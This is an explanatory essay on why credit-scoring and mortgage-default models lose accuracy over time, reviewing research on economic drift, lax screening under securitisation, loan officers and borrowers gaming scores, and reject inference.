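The size of the error depended heavily on the years involved. The default rate on purchase loans rose from 3.5 percent for loans made in 2004 to 11.8 percent for 2007, then fell to 1.4 percent for 2015. Models trained on 2006 loans underpredicted 2007 defaults by 37 percent for purchase loans and 52 percent for refinance loans. The 2007 purchase model overpredicted defaults in every other year, from 12 percent too high for 2008 loans to 363 percent too high for 2015 loans. The 2012 purchase model had much smaller errors over the next four years, between −20 and 5 percent.

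Assuming that the default rate would stay the same would sometimes have been more accurate than using the model. The 2006 rate of 8.6 percent would have been 27 percent too low for 2007 purchase loans. The model's error of −37 percent implies a prediction of about 7.4 percent, so the 2007 borrowers looked slightly safer than the 2006 ones when judged by 2006 patterns. One likely reason is that the share of fixed-rate loans had risen from 78 to 90 percent. Over longer gaps, the model was more accurate than assuming a constant rate. Applying the 2007 default rate to 2015 loans would have produced an error of about 730 percent, twice the model's.

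These tests also make the models look better than they would have been in practice. Loan outcomes are tracked for 24 months, so a model trained on all of 2006's loans could not have been ready before the end of 2008. That was too late to use it on 2007 loans, and the worst lending was already over.

### Why the weights moved

A borrower in trouble can usually sell the home and repay the loan, unless the home is worth less than the debt. This is the main reason the size of a loan relative to the home's value matters. Whether a borrower who made a small down payment ends up owing more than the home is worth depends on how house prices change after the loan begins, so the weight a model gives the down payment reflects the price changes in its training years.

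Kiefer and Mayock checked this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which surveys the same US households every two years. Around 2000, a household whose mortgage debt was 10 percentage points higher as a share of its home's value was about 1 percentage point more likely to owe more than the home was worth two years later. For households surveyed in 2009, the increase was 5.3 points. By contrast, the link between the share of income a household spent on its mortgage and that same share two years later hardly changed.

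The weights in the mortgage models also changed. A borrower with almost no down payment was 17.6 percentage points more likely to default than one with a large down payment on a 2007 purchase loan, but only 0.9 points more likely on a 2016 loan. Some of that fall is unsurprising, because gaps in percentage points shrink when defaults become rarer, and the overall default rate was 6.5 times lower for 2016 loans. The gap between borrowers with the highest and lowest credit scores shrank by a similar factor of 7.5, from 36 points to 4.8, but the down-payment gap shrank by a factor of almost 20. The credit score thus seems to have kept most of its relative predictive value, which fits its steady ranking power in the last section, while the down payment seems to have become much less predictive.

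Kiefer and Mayock found that mortgage models made large errors even on later loans, when private investors had almost left the market. Earlier research had blamed the models' failure on lenders' changing incentives, since lenders that sold their loans to private investors had less reason to check borrowers carefully. That may explain part of the error before 2008, but it fits the later errors less well.

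### Perfect foresight

A better economic forecast would have helped, but less than one might expect. Kiefer and Mayock tested a perfect forecast by adding to their models the actual changes in county house prices, county unemployment and the 30-year mortgage rate over the 24 months after each loan began, which no lender could have known in advance. They call these versions the "perfect foresight" models.

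For 2006 models tested on 2007 loans, foresight cut the error from −37 to −12 percent for purchase loans and from −52 to −32 percent for refinance loans. Large errors remained over longer gaps:

| Trained on | Tested on | Purchase loans | Refinance loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2015 | +42% | +52% |
| 2005 | 2015 | +109% | +86% |
| 2015 | 2005 | −74% | −55% |

Foresight could even make predictions worse. The largest underprediction of 2007 purchase defaults by any single-year model was 85 percent without foresight and 90 percent with it. A likely reason is that a model trained on one year's loans can learn the effect of house prices only from differences within that year, so information about a coming crash is of little use if the training data contain nothing like one. In the two years after the average 2015 purchase loan, local house prices rose by 11 percent. In the two years after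 the average 2007 loan, they fell by 12 percent and unemployment doubled.

### Training on good and bad years together

Kiefer and Mayock then trained each model on twelve years of loans at once and left out only the year they wanted to predict. The errors for purchase loans were:

| Loans made in | Actual default rate | Error without foresight | Error with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3.5% | +94% | −14% |
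| 2005 | 5.1% | +47% | −7% |
| 2006 | 8.6% | −29% | −16% |
| 2007 | 11.8% | −55% | −4% |
| 2008 | 8.4% | −45% | −6% |
| 2009 | 3.8% | +17% | +32% |
| 2010 | 3.3% | +30% | +18% |
| 2011 | 2.7% | +42% | −13% |
| 2012 | 2.1% | +68% | −1% |
| 2013 | 1.8% | +84% | +9% |
| 2014 | 1.6% | +112% | +28% |
| 2015 | 1.4% | +111% | +32% |
| 2016 | 1.8% | +62% | +5% |

Without foresight, the models trained on mixed data predicted too few defaults in the bad years and too many in the good ones, but they avoided the most extreme errors of the single-year models. Adding foresight brought every error to between −16 and 32 percent. No lender could have achieved this, because the model for 2007 used loans made as late as 2016 and the true path of the economy. But the result suggests that the remedies work best together, since a model needs past examples to learn how a crash affects defaults and a forecast to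 predict when those effects will recur.

Refinance loans fit this pattern less well. Even with both aids, the models overpredicted defaults by 303 percent for 2014 and 563 percent for 2015. Defaults on these loans were so rare that modest errors were large in percentage terms. In 2015 the actual rate was 0.5 percent and the predicted rate was about 3.4 percent. Some of the published refinance figures may also be wrong, since the errors for 2006 and 2007 are identical to two decimal places with and without foresight.

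*Mortgage-Default Research and the Recent Foreclosure Crisis* (Foote and Willen, 2017) describes a calculation from before the crash that supports the result for purchase loans. In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers calculated that pools of subprime mortgages would lose a little over 17 percent of their value if house prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years. That loss implies default on about a third of the loans, if lenders recover half of each bad debt. In July 2008, J.P. Morgan also estimated losses of just over 17 percent for pools of loans from late 2005. Its estimate rose to about 23 percent by 2010, as house prices fell further than Lehman's scenario had assumed.

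Foote and Willen, economists at the Boston Fed, conclude that the profession understood how borrowers would respond to falling house prices but did not foresee the fall. Kiefer and Mayock's findings are less favorable, because their single-year models predicted poorly even with the true prices. Differences in training data probably explain this. Researchers had already seen how borrowers behave in a bust, because house prices had fallen in oil-producing states in the 1980s and in California and Massachusetts in the early 1990s. The Lehman example is only a rough check, because it compares one forecast with another and prices actually fell more steeply than in the scenario.

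### When tighter lending hides the drift

A lender that watches only its default rate can mistake a change in whom it lends to for a change in how risky people are. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, give an example from mortgages bought by Fannie Mae. Of the loans made in the second quarter of 2006, 2.88 percent defaulted, compared with 0.58 percent of those made in the second quarter of 2010. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, the rate fell from 6.36 to 2.77 percent, so a lender looking only at these figures could conclude that low scorers had become much safer.

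Lenders had become much stricter after the crisis, so the low scorers who still got loans in 2010 were stronger in other ways. A model trained on the 2006 loans accounted for those strengths and predicted that 2.4 percent of the 2010 group would default. If the model was well calibrated for 2006, the better mix of borrowers should have lowered the default rate from 6.36 to 2.4 percent. The actual rate was 2.77 percent, so low scorers with the same recorded facts had become riskier. Covariate shift lowered the default rate by more than concept drift raised it, so the overall fall hid the increase in risk.

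To locate the drift, Lesnik and Schäfer fitted simple rules to the difference between the scores of the 2006 model and a new 2010 model. The rules marked down borrowers with low credit scores or high debts relative to income, and marked up loans that were small relative to the home's value. Both researchers are affiliated with Stratyfy, a software vendor, and the paper promotes this kind of rule model, but the comparison of 2.4 with 2.77 percent doesn't depend on the rules.

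All the models so far rely on facts from the start of a loan. Lenders also use behavioural scores, which track a customer's balances and late payments afterwards. These inputs move with the economy, but the weights on them usually stay fixed. Nikolaidis, Doumpos and Zopounidis (2017), in *Exploring Population Drift on Consumer Credit Behavioral Scoring*, studied how this affects predictive power in Greece, where a crisis that began in 2009 hit consumer credit hard. When incomes collapse, careful borrowers miss payments too, so a missed payment may no longer indicate the same risk as when the lender built the score.

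### Simple and flexible models

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, the statistician David Hand (2006) argued that using a more flexible model, such as a decision tree or a neural network, does not make predictions of risk last longer. He began by observing that simple methods already capture most of what is predictable. On ten data sets picked at random, he compared linear discriminant analysis, which weights and adds the inputs, with the best result he could find for any method. The simple method achieved between 85 and 100 percent of the best result's improvement over always guessing the most common outcome.

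The rest of the improvement comes from finer details of the training data, and Hand expects those details to change first. A simple weighted sum can also still rank well after the best weights drift somewhat, because many different sets of weights produce almost the same score when the inputs are strongly correlated. For ten standardised inputs that each have a correlation of 0.8 with all the others, Hand's formula guarantees a correlation of at least 0.82 between an equally weighted score and one with any other positive weights.

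Hand's evidence on drift comes from 92,258 personal loans with 24-month terms that a large UK bank made between 1993 and 1997. He trained a decision tree and a linear discriminant on alternate customers among the first 5,000, then tested both on the other customers in that group and on alternate customers from there to the 60,000th. The tree's errors were less costly at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer. He points out that the bank would have had to wait two years to learn how the first 5,000 loans turned out. By then it would have reached roughly its 40,000th customer, so most of the tree's advantage came before the bank could have used it.

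The training set held only 2,500 customers, and a tree trained on so few cases is likely to pick up patterns that don't last. A modern lender with millions of loans could estimate the same patterns far more reliably, though they might still change.

*Comment* (Gayler, 2006), one of several replies the journal printed, largely agreed but offered no new data. Gayler, a practitioner at the credit-data company Baycorp Advantage, noted that a model's oldest data are commonly three years old at launch, and that lenders often keep the model for another three years and sometimes for more than five. By then, a tree might predict worse than the simple model. He suggested a compromise in which the simple model makes the main prediction and a tree adjusts for what it missed, which would limit the loss of accuracy if the tree became outdated.

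In *Comment*, Stine was less satisfied because, given Hand's experience, he had expected many more examples of complex models failing. In *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that statisticians have good tools for drift, such as Kalman filters, which revise a model's estimates as new observations arrive. But he complained that people seldom build them into classifiers.

Kiefer and Mayock's mortgages provide a much larger test. Alongside logistic regression, they used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and they gave it perfect foresight too. Its errors were typically larger than those of logistic regression with the same inputs. Training across the cycle did not solve the problem either. For 2007 purchase loans, the single-year forests had errors between −96 and 55 percent, while the forest trained on all the other years overpredicted defaults by 216 percent. Training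 on mixed data did prevent the most severe underpredictions.

But the comparison puts the forest at a disadvantage. The logistic models added up probabilities, whereas the forest counted a loan as a default only if more than 70 percent of its 2,000 trees voted that way, a threshold Kiefer and Mayock had tuned on 2004 loans. This kind of count can be far off even if the votes still rank the loans well. The forest trained on 2007, the worst year, predicted 543 defaults among 2015 purchase loans, when 9,619 occurred. The logistic regression trained on the same year without foresight predicted more than four times the actual number. Drift alone is unlikely to push two models so far in opposite directions, so the voting rule probably accounts for part of the forest's error.

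Evidence on newer methods is thinner. Lesnik and Schäfer's 2006 and 2010 models were both boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The 2006 model's default prediction for low scorers in 2010 was only 13 percent too low, despite the crisis in between. That is encouraging, but it covers one group in one quarter, and without a logistic regression trained on the same 2006 loans, we can't tell which kind of model stays accurate longer. Hand's neural network example, which used 208 sonar readings, supports his point about diminishing returns because the first simple network brought most of the gain, but it did not involve drift.

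Models can also fit the past too closely for reasons other than flexibility. In a Central Bank of Brazil working paper, *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk*, Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on one bank's loans with models trained on the whole banking system's. Their data covered small-business loans from 425 lenders between 2014 and 2017. They judged each model by the correlation between its predictions and actual defaults. Doubling every prediction would leave that correlation unchanged, so it is closer to a measure of ranking power than of calibration.

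The single-bank models fitted their training data better, but that lead was a poor guide to later performance. In 48 comparisons across six banks and eight months, the model that fitted better in training also did better on later loans only 26 times, about as often as expected by chance. A method that simulated future defaults from each model's average prediction picked the better model 34 times, and one based on Bayesian estimates picked it 32 times. Because the comparisons reuse the same six banks, these counts are weaker evidence than 48 independent comparisons would be. Still, they extend Hand's warning to models of equal complexity, since a small lead in training may not hold on later loans.

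### Elapsed time or changed conditions

Kiefer and Mayock say that prediction errors grow with both the number of years between training and test and the difference in economic conditions. Their thirteen years of data contain only one boom and one bust, so the two often increase together. When they don't, the difference in conditions usually matters more.

The 2006 purchase model's error was 37 percent after one year, while the 2012 model's was 20 percent after four. The 2007 model's error was 363 percent on loans made eight years later, but at most 263 percent on loans made nine years later, when defaults had begun to rise again. If age were the main cause, the error should have been larger in the ninth year. When the models were trained on mixed data and given the true path of the economy, their errors on purchase loans stayed moderate in every year.

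The strongest evidence that elapsed time matters comes from comparing purchase loans made in 2005 and 2015. House prices rose on average and unemployment fell in the two years after each set of loans was made, so a perfect-foresight model trained on one year should have predicted defaults in the other reasonably well. Instead, the errors were +109 and −74 percent. The models already accounted for recorded facts such as credit scores and fixed interest rates, so the most likely explanation is that something the data did not capture changed over the decade, such as how carefully lenders checked what borrowers told them.

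Prediction error therefore seems to grow as lending practices and the economy move further from what they were when the model was trained. These changes can build up over time, but elapsed time is a poor gauge of how far a model has drifted, and retraining on a fixed schedule could come too late in a year like 2007. A lender can track house prices and unemployment monthly, but if its own checks have become laxer, it may find out only when the loans go bad, up to two years after it made them.

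## How lenders and borrowers adapt to a score

House prices and unemployment change regardless of which model a lender uses, but some drift comes from the use of the model itself. People who know that a score decides who gets a loan have a reason to change its inputs. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relation observed under one economic policy may not hold under another, since people adjust to the new policy. Applied to scoring, this "Lucas critique" implies that a relation between inputs and default estimated under one set of incentives can fail once people act on the model, which produces concept drift. Borrowers, lenders and lenders' staff can all cause this drift.

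### Loans made to be sold

In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) looked for this effect in US subprime mortgages made between 1997 and 2006. Over those years, the share of these loans that lenders securitised (sold to investors in bundles) rose from about 30 percent to almost 85 percent.

Their explanation depends on what a buyer of loans can check. The buyer can verify "hard" information that the lender passes on, such as a FICO score or the loan-to-value ratio (the loan's size relative to the home's value). "Soft" information is what a loan officer learns from an interview or a close look at the file, for instance that the applicant may soon lose a job or that an appraiser has inflated the home's value.

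Suppose two applicants have the same hard information, but an interview would reveal that one of them will probably default. A lender that keeps its loans has good reason to pay for the interview and refuse that applicant. A lender that sells its loans gets the same price for both, because the buyer sees only the hard information. This lender gains nothing from the interview and stops holding it. Buyers expect this and pay less than they would for carefully screened loans. A default model fitted while lenders still held interviews will then predict too few defaults, because the borrowers in its training data had passed an interview.

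If lenders stopped using soft information, their interest rates should have come to depend more on hard information. FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with similar scores also narrowed, about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher ones. This narrowing helps rule out the rival explanation that cheaper funding simply let lenders take on riskier borrowers, which should have widened the range of rates at each score. The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation grew.

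They then fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults within 24 months on later loans. Subtracting their average errors from the actual default rates gives the model's predictions:

| Loans made in | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Share of defaults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
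| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

Borrowers in 2004 looked half as risky on paper as those in 2001, but they defaulted almost as often. The 2006 figure probably understates the problem because the data ended in May 2008, before some of the 2006 loans had been open for 24 months.

The errors were largest where soft information should matter most. They grew as scores fell and loan-to-value ratios rose. For 2006 loans, a score 70 points lower added about 8 percentage points to the error. Even when Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, it underpredicted the 2006 default rate by 20.1 percentage points for borrowers who had not fully documented their income and assets, compared with 9.8 for those who had. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in largely the same zip codes, so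 differences in local house prices are unlikely to explain the gap.

As a placebo test, they predicted defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, when lenders still kept most of their subprime loans. The model should do well here if the theory is right, and its errors were only 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Comparing these errors with the table above slightly overstates the support for the theory, because the main model was six years old by 2006 while the placebo models were new. The models refitted every year are a fairer comparison because they were just as new, and their errors were still 2.8 to 3.4 points on poorly documented loans from 2001 to 2003, when house prices were rising.

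Falling house prices did contribute to the error on later loans. Rajan and colleagues gave the yearly refitted model the actual change in state house prices over the two years after each loan. The error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans, leaving 59 percent of it, and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans, leaving 40 percent. Some of the remaining error may still be due to house prices, since a state average understates the fall in the worst-hit towns, or to unemployment, which the model did not include.

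The rating agencies seem to have missed the change. If they had foreseen it, they should have demanded a thicker cushion against losses for the loan pools where a default model made the largest errors, but Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between the size of the cushion and the errors. In November 2007 Standard & Poor's raised the defaults its own model predicted on loans without documentation by about 60 percent.

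### After private investors left

Kiefer and Mayock object that their models also failed after private securitisation collapsed. They blame changes in the economy instead.

Lax screening and changing economic conditions each explain something that the other does not. Lax screening explains why the errors before the crash all ran in one direction, why they appeared while house prices were still rising, and why documentation made such a difference. Changing economic conditions explain why models trained on bad years later predicted far too many defaults on both ordinary and subprime mortgages.

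The objection is also weaker than it first appears. Private investors left the market, but many lenders still did not keep the loans they made, because they went on selling them to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. And the Lucas critique applies to any change in incentives, including one that makes lenders more careful. Stricter checks after the crisis would make an older model predict too many defaults, which would help explain why a model trained on 2005 loans mispredicted defaults on 2015 loans, and vice versa.

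The two accounts lead to different advice about training data. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can make a model worse by mixing periods in which lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock found that training logistic models on good and bad years together prevented the models' most extreme errors. Both can be right, because old loans are useful if they show how borrowers behave in a crash but misleading if the lenders who made them did checks that today's lenders skip.

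### Lending at 620

A cleaner test of lax screening would compare borrowers who are equally risky but whose loans are not equally easy to sell. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, attempted this comparison around a FICO score of 620, a rule-of-thumb cutoff in the subprime market above which loans were easier to sell. A borrower who scores 621 is nearly the same risk as one who scores 619 and, if anything, should be slightly less likely to default. Keys and colleagues found more defaults among the loans that were easier to sell, and took this as evidence that lenders had screened those borrowers less carefully.

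The economists Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman argued instead that lenders had adopted the 620 cutoff because Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's underwriting guidelines called for a closer look at applicants below it. A lender following those guidelines would screen more carefully below 620 even on loans it meant to keep, so a jump in defaults at the cutoff would not show that selling loans made lenders careless. They reported that the loan data fit their explanation better.

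The dispute is therefore about whether loans really became easier to sell at 620 or lenders only checked them less. The answer makes little difference to the score's reliability. Under either explanation, lenders checked applicants just below 620 more strictly than those just above it, and near that line the score ranked the people who got loans in the wrong order.

### Five attempts in thirteen minutes

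*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines a large European bank that let a score, rather than its staff, decide whether to reject loan applicants. Loan officers entered an applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24. They could not overrule a rejection, but they could change the details and try again. Their bonus, worth up to 25 percent of salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid.

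The bank's official records kept only the last attempt for each application. One risk-management system kept them all, which the loan officers generally did not know, and it recorded 442,255 attempts for 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010. In one case from May 2009, when an applicant needed a rating of 11 or better, an officer requested a loan of €4,000:

| Time | Income entered | Debts entered | Rating | Result |
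|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer cancels |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Loan granted |

The officer seems to have been looking for the largest debt that would still pass.

Most repeat attempts are harder to judge, since an officer may be correcting a typing error. But repeat attempts were more common near the cut-off, and typing errors should be no more common there than elsewhere. In January 2009, worried about the economy, the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 and left its officers' sales targets unchanged. The gaming moved with the cut-off. For applications that first came out at 12, which had passed before the change and failed after it, the average number of attempts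 rose from 1.9 to 2.8, while the average for applications first rated 10 or better barely changed.

Default rates also point to manipulation. Among loans accepted right at the cut-off, those that had taken more than two attempts defaulted more often within 12 months:

| Period | Rating at the cut-off | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2009 | 14 | 7.1% | 12.2% |
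| From January 2009 | 11 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

The number of attempts made almost no difference to defaults among applicants rated two classes better than the cut-off. Defaults were also more common when the officer had made the attempts in quick succession or had lowered the applicant's debts and costs. Berg and colleagues point out that an officer needed a document to prove extra income but could lower the debts just by leaving some out.

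This kind of gaming also corrupts the data for the next model. A developer who refitted the rating system from the official records would see a borrower with €10,000 of debt who defaulted, and would underestimate how strongly low debt predicts repayment.

The journal version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) reports that manipulation by loan officers was widespread and cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. How a bank pays its staff can affect defaults even where officers have more say over approvals. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) found that when a company switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume, originations rose by 31 percent and default rates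 by 28 percent.

### What a higher score costs

Borrowers can change inputs too. Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. In its simplest form, a person changes an input whenever the gain from passing exceeds the cost of the change. If passing is worth G to an applicant and each extra point costs k, the applicant will pay to reach the cut-off when

k × (cut-off − natural score) < G

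where the natural score is the one the applicant would have without trying to influence it.

Suppose a loan is worth $500 to each applicant and raising a score by one point costs $25. It is then worthwhile for an applicant to buy up to almost 20 points. If the cut-off is 600 on the scale used earlier, people with natural scores down to about 580 will pass, and about 6.3 percent of those at the bottom will default, compared with the 3.2 percent the lender expected. The lender can raise the cut-off to 620, which again keeps out everyone with a natural score below 600. But an applicant with a natural score of 605, who would have passed the original cut-off without paying anything, now has to spend $375 to get the loan.

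This remedy works only if each point costs everyone the same. If some people can buy points for $10 each, they can raise their scores by almost 50, and those with natural scores just above 570 will pass along with those just above 600. The score then ranks people partly by how cheaply they can raise it, and a new cut-off cannot correct that.

Some people pay to raise their credit scores. A US cardholder can add another person to an account as an authorised user, and the account's history may then appear in that person's credit file. Parents do this to help their children build credit. Brokers also charge strangers a fee to be added, and pay cardholders with good records to add them. This practice, known as piggybacking, can raise a stranger's score even if their finances haven't improved. FICO announced in 2007 that its next score, FICO 8, would ignore authorised-user accounts. It dropped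 the plan the following year, partly because US fair-lending rules protect spouses who build a credit record on a shared account, and said it would try to tell genuine users from paying strangers instead.

Rajan and colleagues tested whether inflated scores could explain the defaults that their model missed. If borrowers had raised their scores just long enough to get a mortgage, the scores should have dropped soon afterwards. In a second set of subprime loans, drops within a year were more common among high scorers than low scorers, and equally common whether or not borrowers had documented their income. The model's errors followed the opposite pattern, so short-lived gaming is unlikely to be their main cause. The test could not detect a boost that lasted longer than a year.

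### A field experiment in Kenya

Lenders usually try to limit gaming by keeping the formula secret and retraining the model when it stops working. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tests the alternative of estimating in advance how people will respond and choosing the formula accordingly.

In their model, a person receives a payment that rises by β for each unit of some behaviour, such as calls made. Departing from one's natural behaviour costs ½ × c × (change)², so each further step costs more than the last. People keep going until another step would cost as much as it earns, which gives

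change = β ÷ c

The more weight a score puts on a behaviour, and the easier that behaviour is to fake, the more people will fake it. A standard regression doesn't account for this, because its weights are set to best fit how people behave when they aren't trying to influence the score. In the "strategy-robust" version, the weights are set to fit best after everyone has responded to them.

If c is the same for everyone, gaming shifts every prediction by the same amount. This harms only calibration, and subtracting a constant from every prediction corrects it. If c varies between people, gaming also harms the ranking, as in the $25 and $10 example above.

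To measure how hard it is to manipulate different behaviours, Björkegren and colleagues built a smartphone app that recorded how people in Kenya used their phones, much like the apps digital lenders use to collect data for credit scores. They first randomly assigned participants to be paid for particular behaviours, such as making more calls or receiving more texts, and measured how much each behaviour changed. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing texts and calls were easier than incoming ones. Participants found it harder to change the variation in their call lengths than the average length. The difficulty also varied between people, and those who considered themselves good with technology found manipulation easier.

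Next, the app offered people money if it guessed from their phone use that they were a certain type of person. One message promised up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings for being identified as a high earner. The strategy-robust formulas classified people more accurately on average than formulas from LASSO, a standard method that drops weak predictors. LASSO offers little protection against gaming because it keeps the inputs that predict best in the training data, even if they are the easiest to fake.

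In the experiment, telling participants how the formula worked reduced the performance of standard formulas by 23 percent, but that of strategy-robust ones by only 9.3 percent. The standard errors were 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the second figure in particular is imprecise. The stakes were realistic, since average weekly payouts were close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, but the app made no loans. Participants were invited to game its predictions of traits such as income and intelligence, so the results show how people respond to a formula but not how much a lender would save in defaults.

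### Borrowers and lenders in Nairobi

Borrowers from digital lenders in Kenya adapt in ways that a better choice of weights would not prevent. Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, spent nine months of 2025 among people who build and use credit-scoring systems in Nairobi. According to World Bank figures they quote, 32 percent of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers. Some borrowers change the SIM card that identifies them, and others repay one digital loan by taking out another elsewhere. Mwesigwa and colleagues link these practices to default rates that have reached 40 percent.

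The link is plausible, but 40 percent is the highest default rate cited, and borrowers have other reasons to default. Lenders in Kenya have been accused of charging more than 100 percent annual interest, which could push even an honest borrower into default. A new SIM card also works differently from the gaming in the experiment. It can separate a borrower from a bad record, so the lender may treat a known defaulter as a new customer, but it doesn't improve any input to the score.

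Lenders have responded by gathering more data about borrowers and relying more on algorithmic scoring. Mwesigwa and colleagues describe staff who use technical and legal workarounds to assemble new kinds of data, and who negotiate over whether a model is performing well enough. Because lenders and borrowers both adapt, it is difficult to tell how much of a change in defaults is due to borrowers and how much to the lender's latest model.

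### Real improvement

Some ways of raising a credit score can also make a borrower more likely to repay, while others are gaming. A borrower who pays down a credit card from savings gains points and owes less, so their odds of repaying probably improve too. If they pay it down with a loan from a lender that doesn't report to the credit bureaus, they gain the same points but owe as much as before, and their odds of repaying don't improve. Refinancing in Kenya can also raise only the score, because the first lender may see a loan repaid on time while the borrower's total debt stays the same or grows.

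A lender can rarely observe motives, but it can compare the default rates of people who recently rose to a given score and people who have had that score for a long time. This is the test suggested earlier for people whose scores rose in the pandemic. The European bank's loans failed a version of this test, since applicants who reached the cut-off after several attempts defaulted more than those who reached it in one or two.

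The distinction also affects how much accuracy a lender loses by explaining its score. In the Kenyan experiment, explaining the score could only do harm, because making more phone calls does not make someone a high earner. Credit scores rely heavily on whether people have paid their bills on time, and for most borrowers the simplest way to improve that record is to pay on time. Telling borrowers that late payments count against them may therefore reduce the score's accuracy by much less than 23 percent, and could even lower defaults. Telling them that authorised-user accounts count in their favour is more likely to help the brokers who sell access to those accounts.

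## What lenders cannot learn from applicants they reject

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. It may know a rejected applicant's income and payment history, but not whether that person would have defaulted. Statisticians call the observed outcomes selective labels, because the lender's decisions determine which applicants have a recorded outcome. Fraud models have a similar problem, since investigators confirm fraud mainly in the payments they check.

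Suppose 100 applicants have identical recorded inputs. Staff interview them all and accept the 40 who come across well, and 2 of those (5 percent) default. Of the other 60, 12 (20 percent) would have defaulted. The lender's records therefore show a default rate of 5 percent for these inputs, while the rate for all 100 applicants would have been 14 percent. If the lender drops the interviews and trains a model on its records, the model will predict 5 percent for everyone with these inputs. The lender will then accept them all, and 14 percent will default. On the scale used earlier, where 20 points double the odds of repayment, the model's scores for these applicants are about 33 points too high.

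The bias comes from the interview, which the records leave out. If the lender had picked the 40 by lottery, about 14 percent of them would have defaulted. Outcomes are "missing at random" when acceptance depends only on recorded facts, and "missing not at random" when it also depends on something unrecorded that is linked to repayment. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the latter, in which staff reject applicants over a court judgment that is not among the model's inputs. A fully automated lender's outcomes are closer to missing at random, but its model still has to extrapolate to kinds of applicant the lender has never accepted.

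### Filling in the missing outcomes

Reject inference means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid and using the estimates to build the next model. In the procedure that the software company MathWorks describes, the modeller fits a logistic regression to the accepted loans, infers an outcome for each rejected application, merges the two groups, builds a new scorecard on the merged data and validates it. Methods differ mainly in what they assume when inferring the outcomes of rejected applications.

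Reweighting skips that step and uses accepted borrowers to represent rejected ones. If the lender accepted one in five applicants of a certain kind, each accepted borrower of that kind counts five times. This works only if acceptance depended on recorded facts alone and every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan. In the example, all 100 applicants have the same recorded facts, so each of the 40 accepted borrowers would count 2.5 times and the estimated default rate would stay at 5 percent.

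Other methods assign outcomes to the rejected applicants. The crudest treats them all as defaulters, which would put the default rate in the example at 62 percent. Parcelling, one of the most popular methods according to Szepannek, sorts rejected applicants into score bands and assigns each band an assumed default rate, usually higher than that of accepted borrowers with similar scores. If the modeller assumes that rejected applicants default twice as often as accepted borrowers, the overall rate comes to 8 percent; if four times as often, it comes to the correct 14 percent. The lender cannot tell from the accepted loans which assumption is right.

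A lender can also ask a credit bureau how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders. This provides real outcomes, but it assumes that applicants would have repaid this lender's loan as they repaid the other one, which may have had a different size or price. It also leaves out anyone whom every lender refused. Suppose half of the 60 rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere and 10 percent of them defaulted, while 30 percent of the other half, who got no loan, would have defaulted. A lender that applied the 10 percent rate to all 60 would estimate an overall default rate of 8 percent.

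### Why accepted loans cannot settle the question

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, which is the starting point of *Can reject inference ever work?* (Hand and Henley, 1993). *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications to Lending Club from 2012. The company made loans on 53,367 of them, of which 8,644 defaulted, and rejected the other 337,277. The default rate among all applicants would have been 2.2 percent if none of the rejected applicants had defaulted, and 89 percent if all of them had. Without further assumptions, the records are compatible with any rate in between.

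One way to narrow the range is to find a "shadow variable", a fact that helps predict default but played no part in the decision to accept. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines a study, co-written by Bücker, that tried this with a German bank's data. The bank received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The study's shadow variable was how long applicants had lived at their current address, which predicted almost nothing. It scored 0.33 on a test of predictive strength where the usual minimum is 10.

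The original study estimated that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of acceptance were about 939 times as high for good risks as for bad ones. In Bücker's reanalysis, values from 1.6 to about 630,000 were compatible with the data, and even that range is not guaranteed to cover the true value as often as it should.

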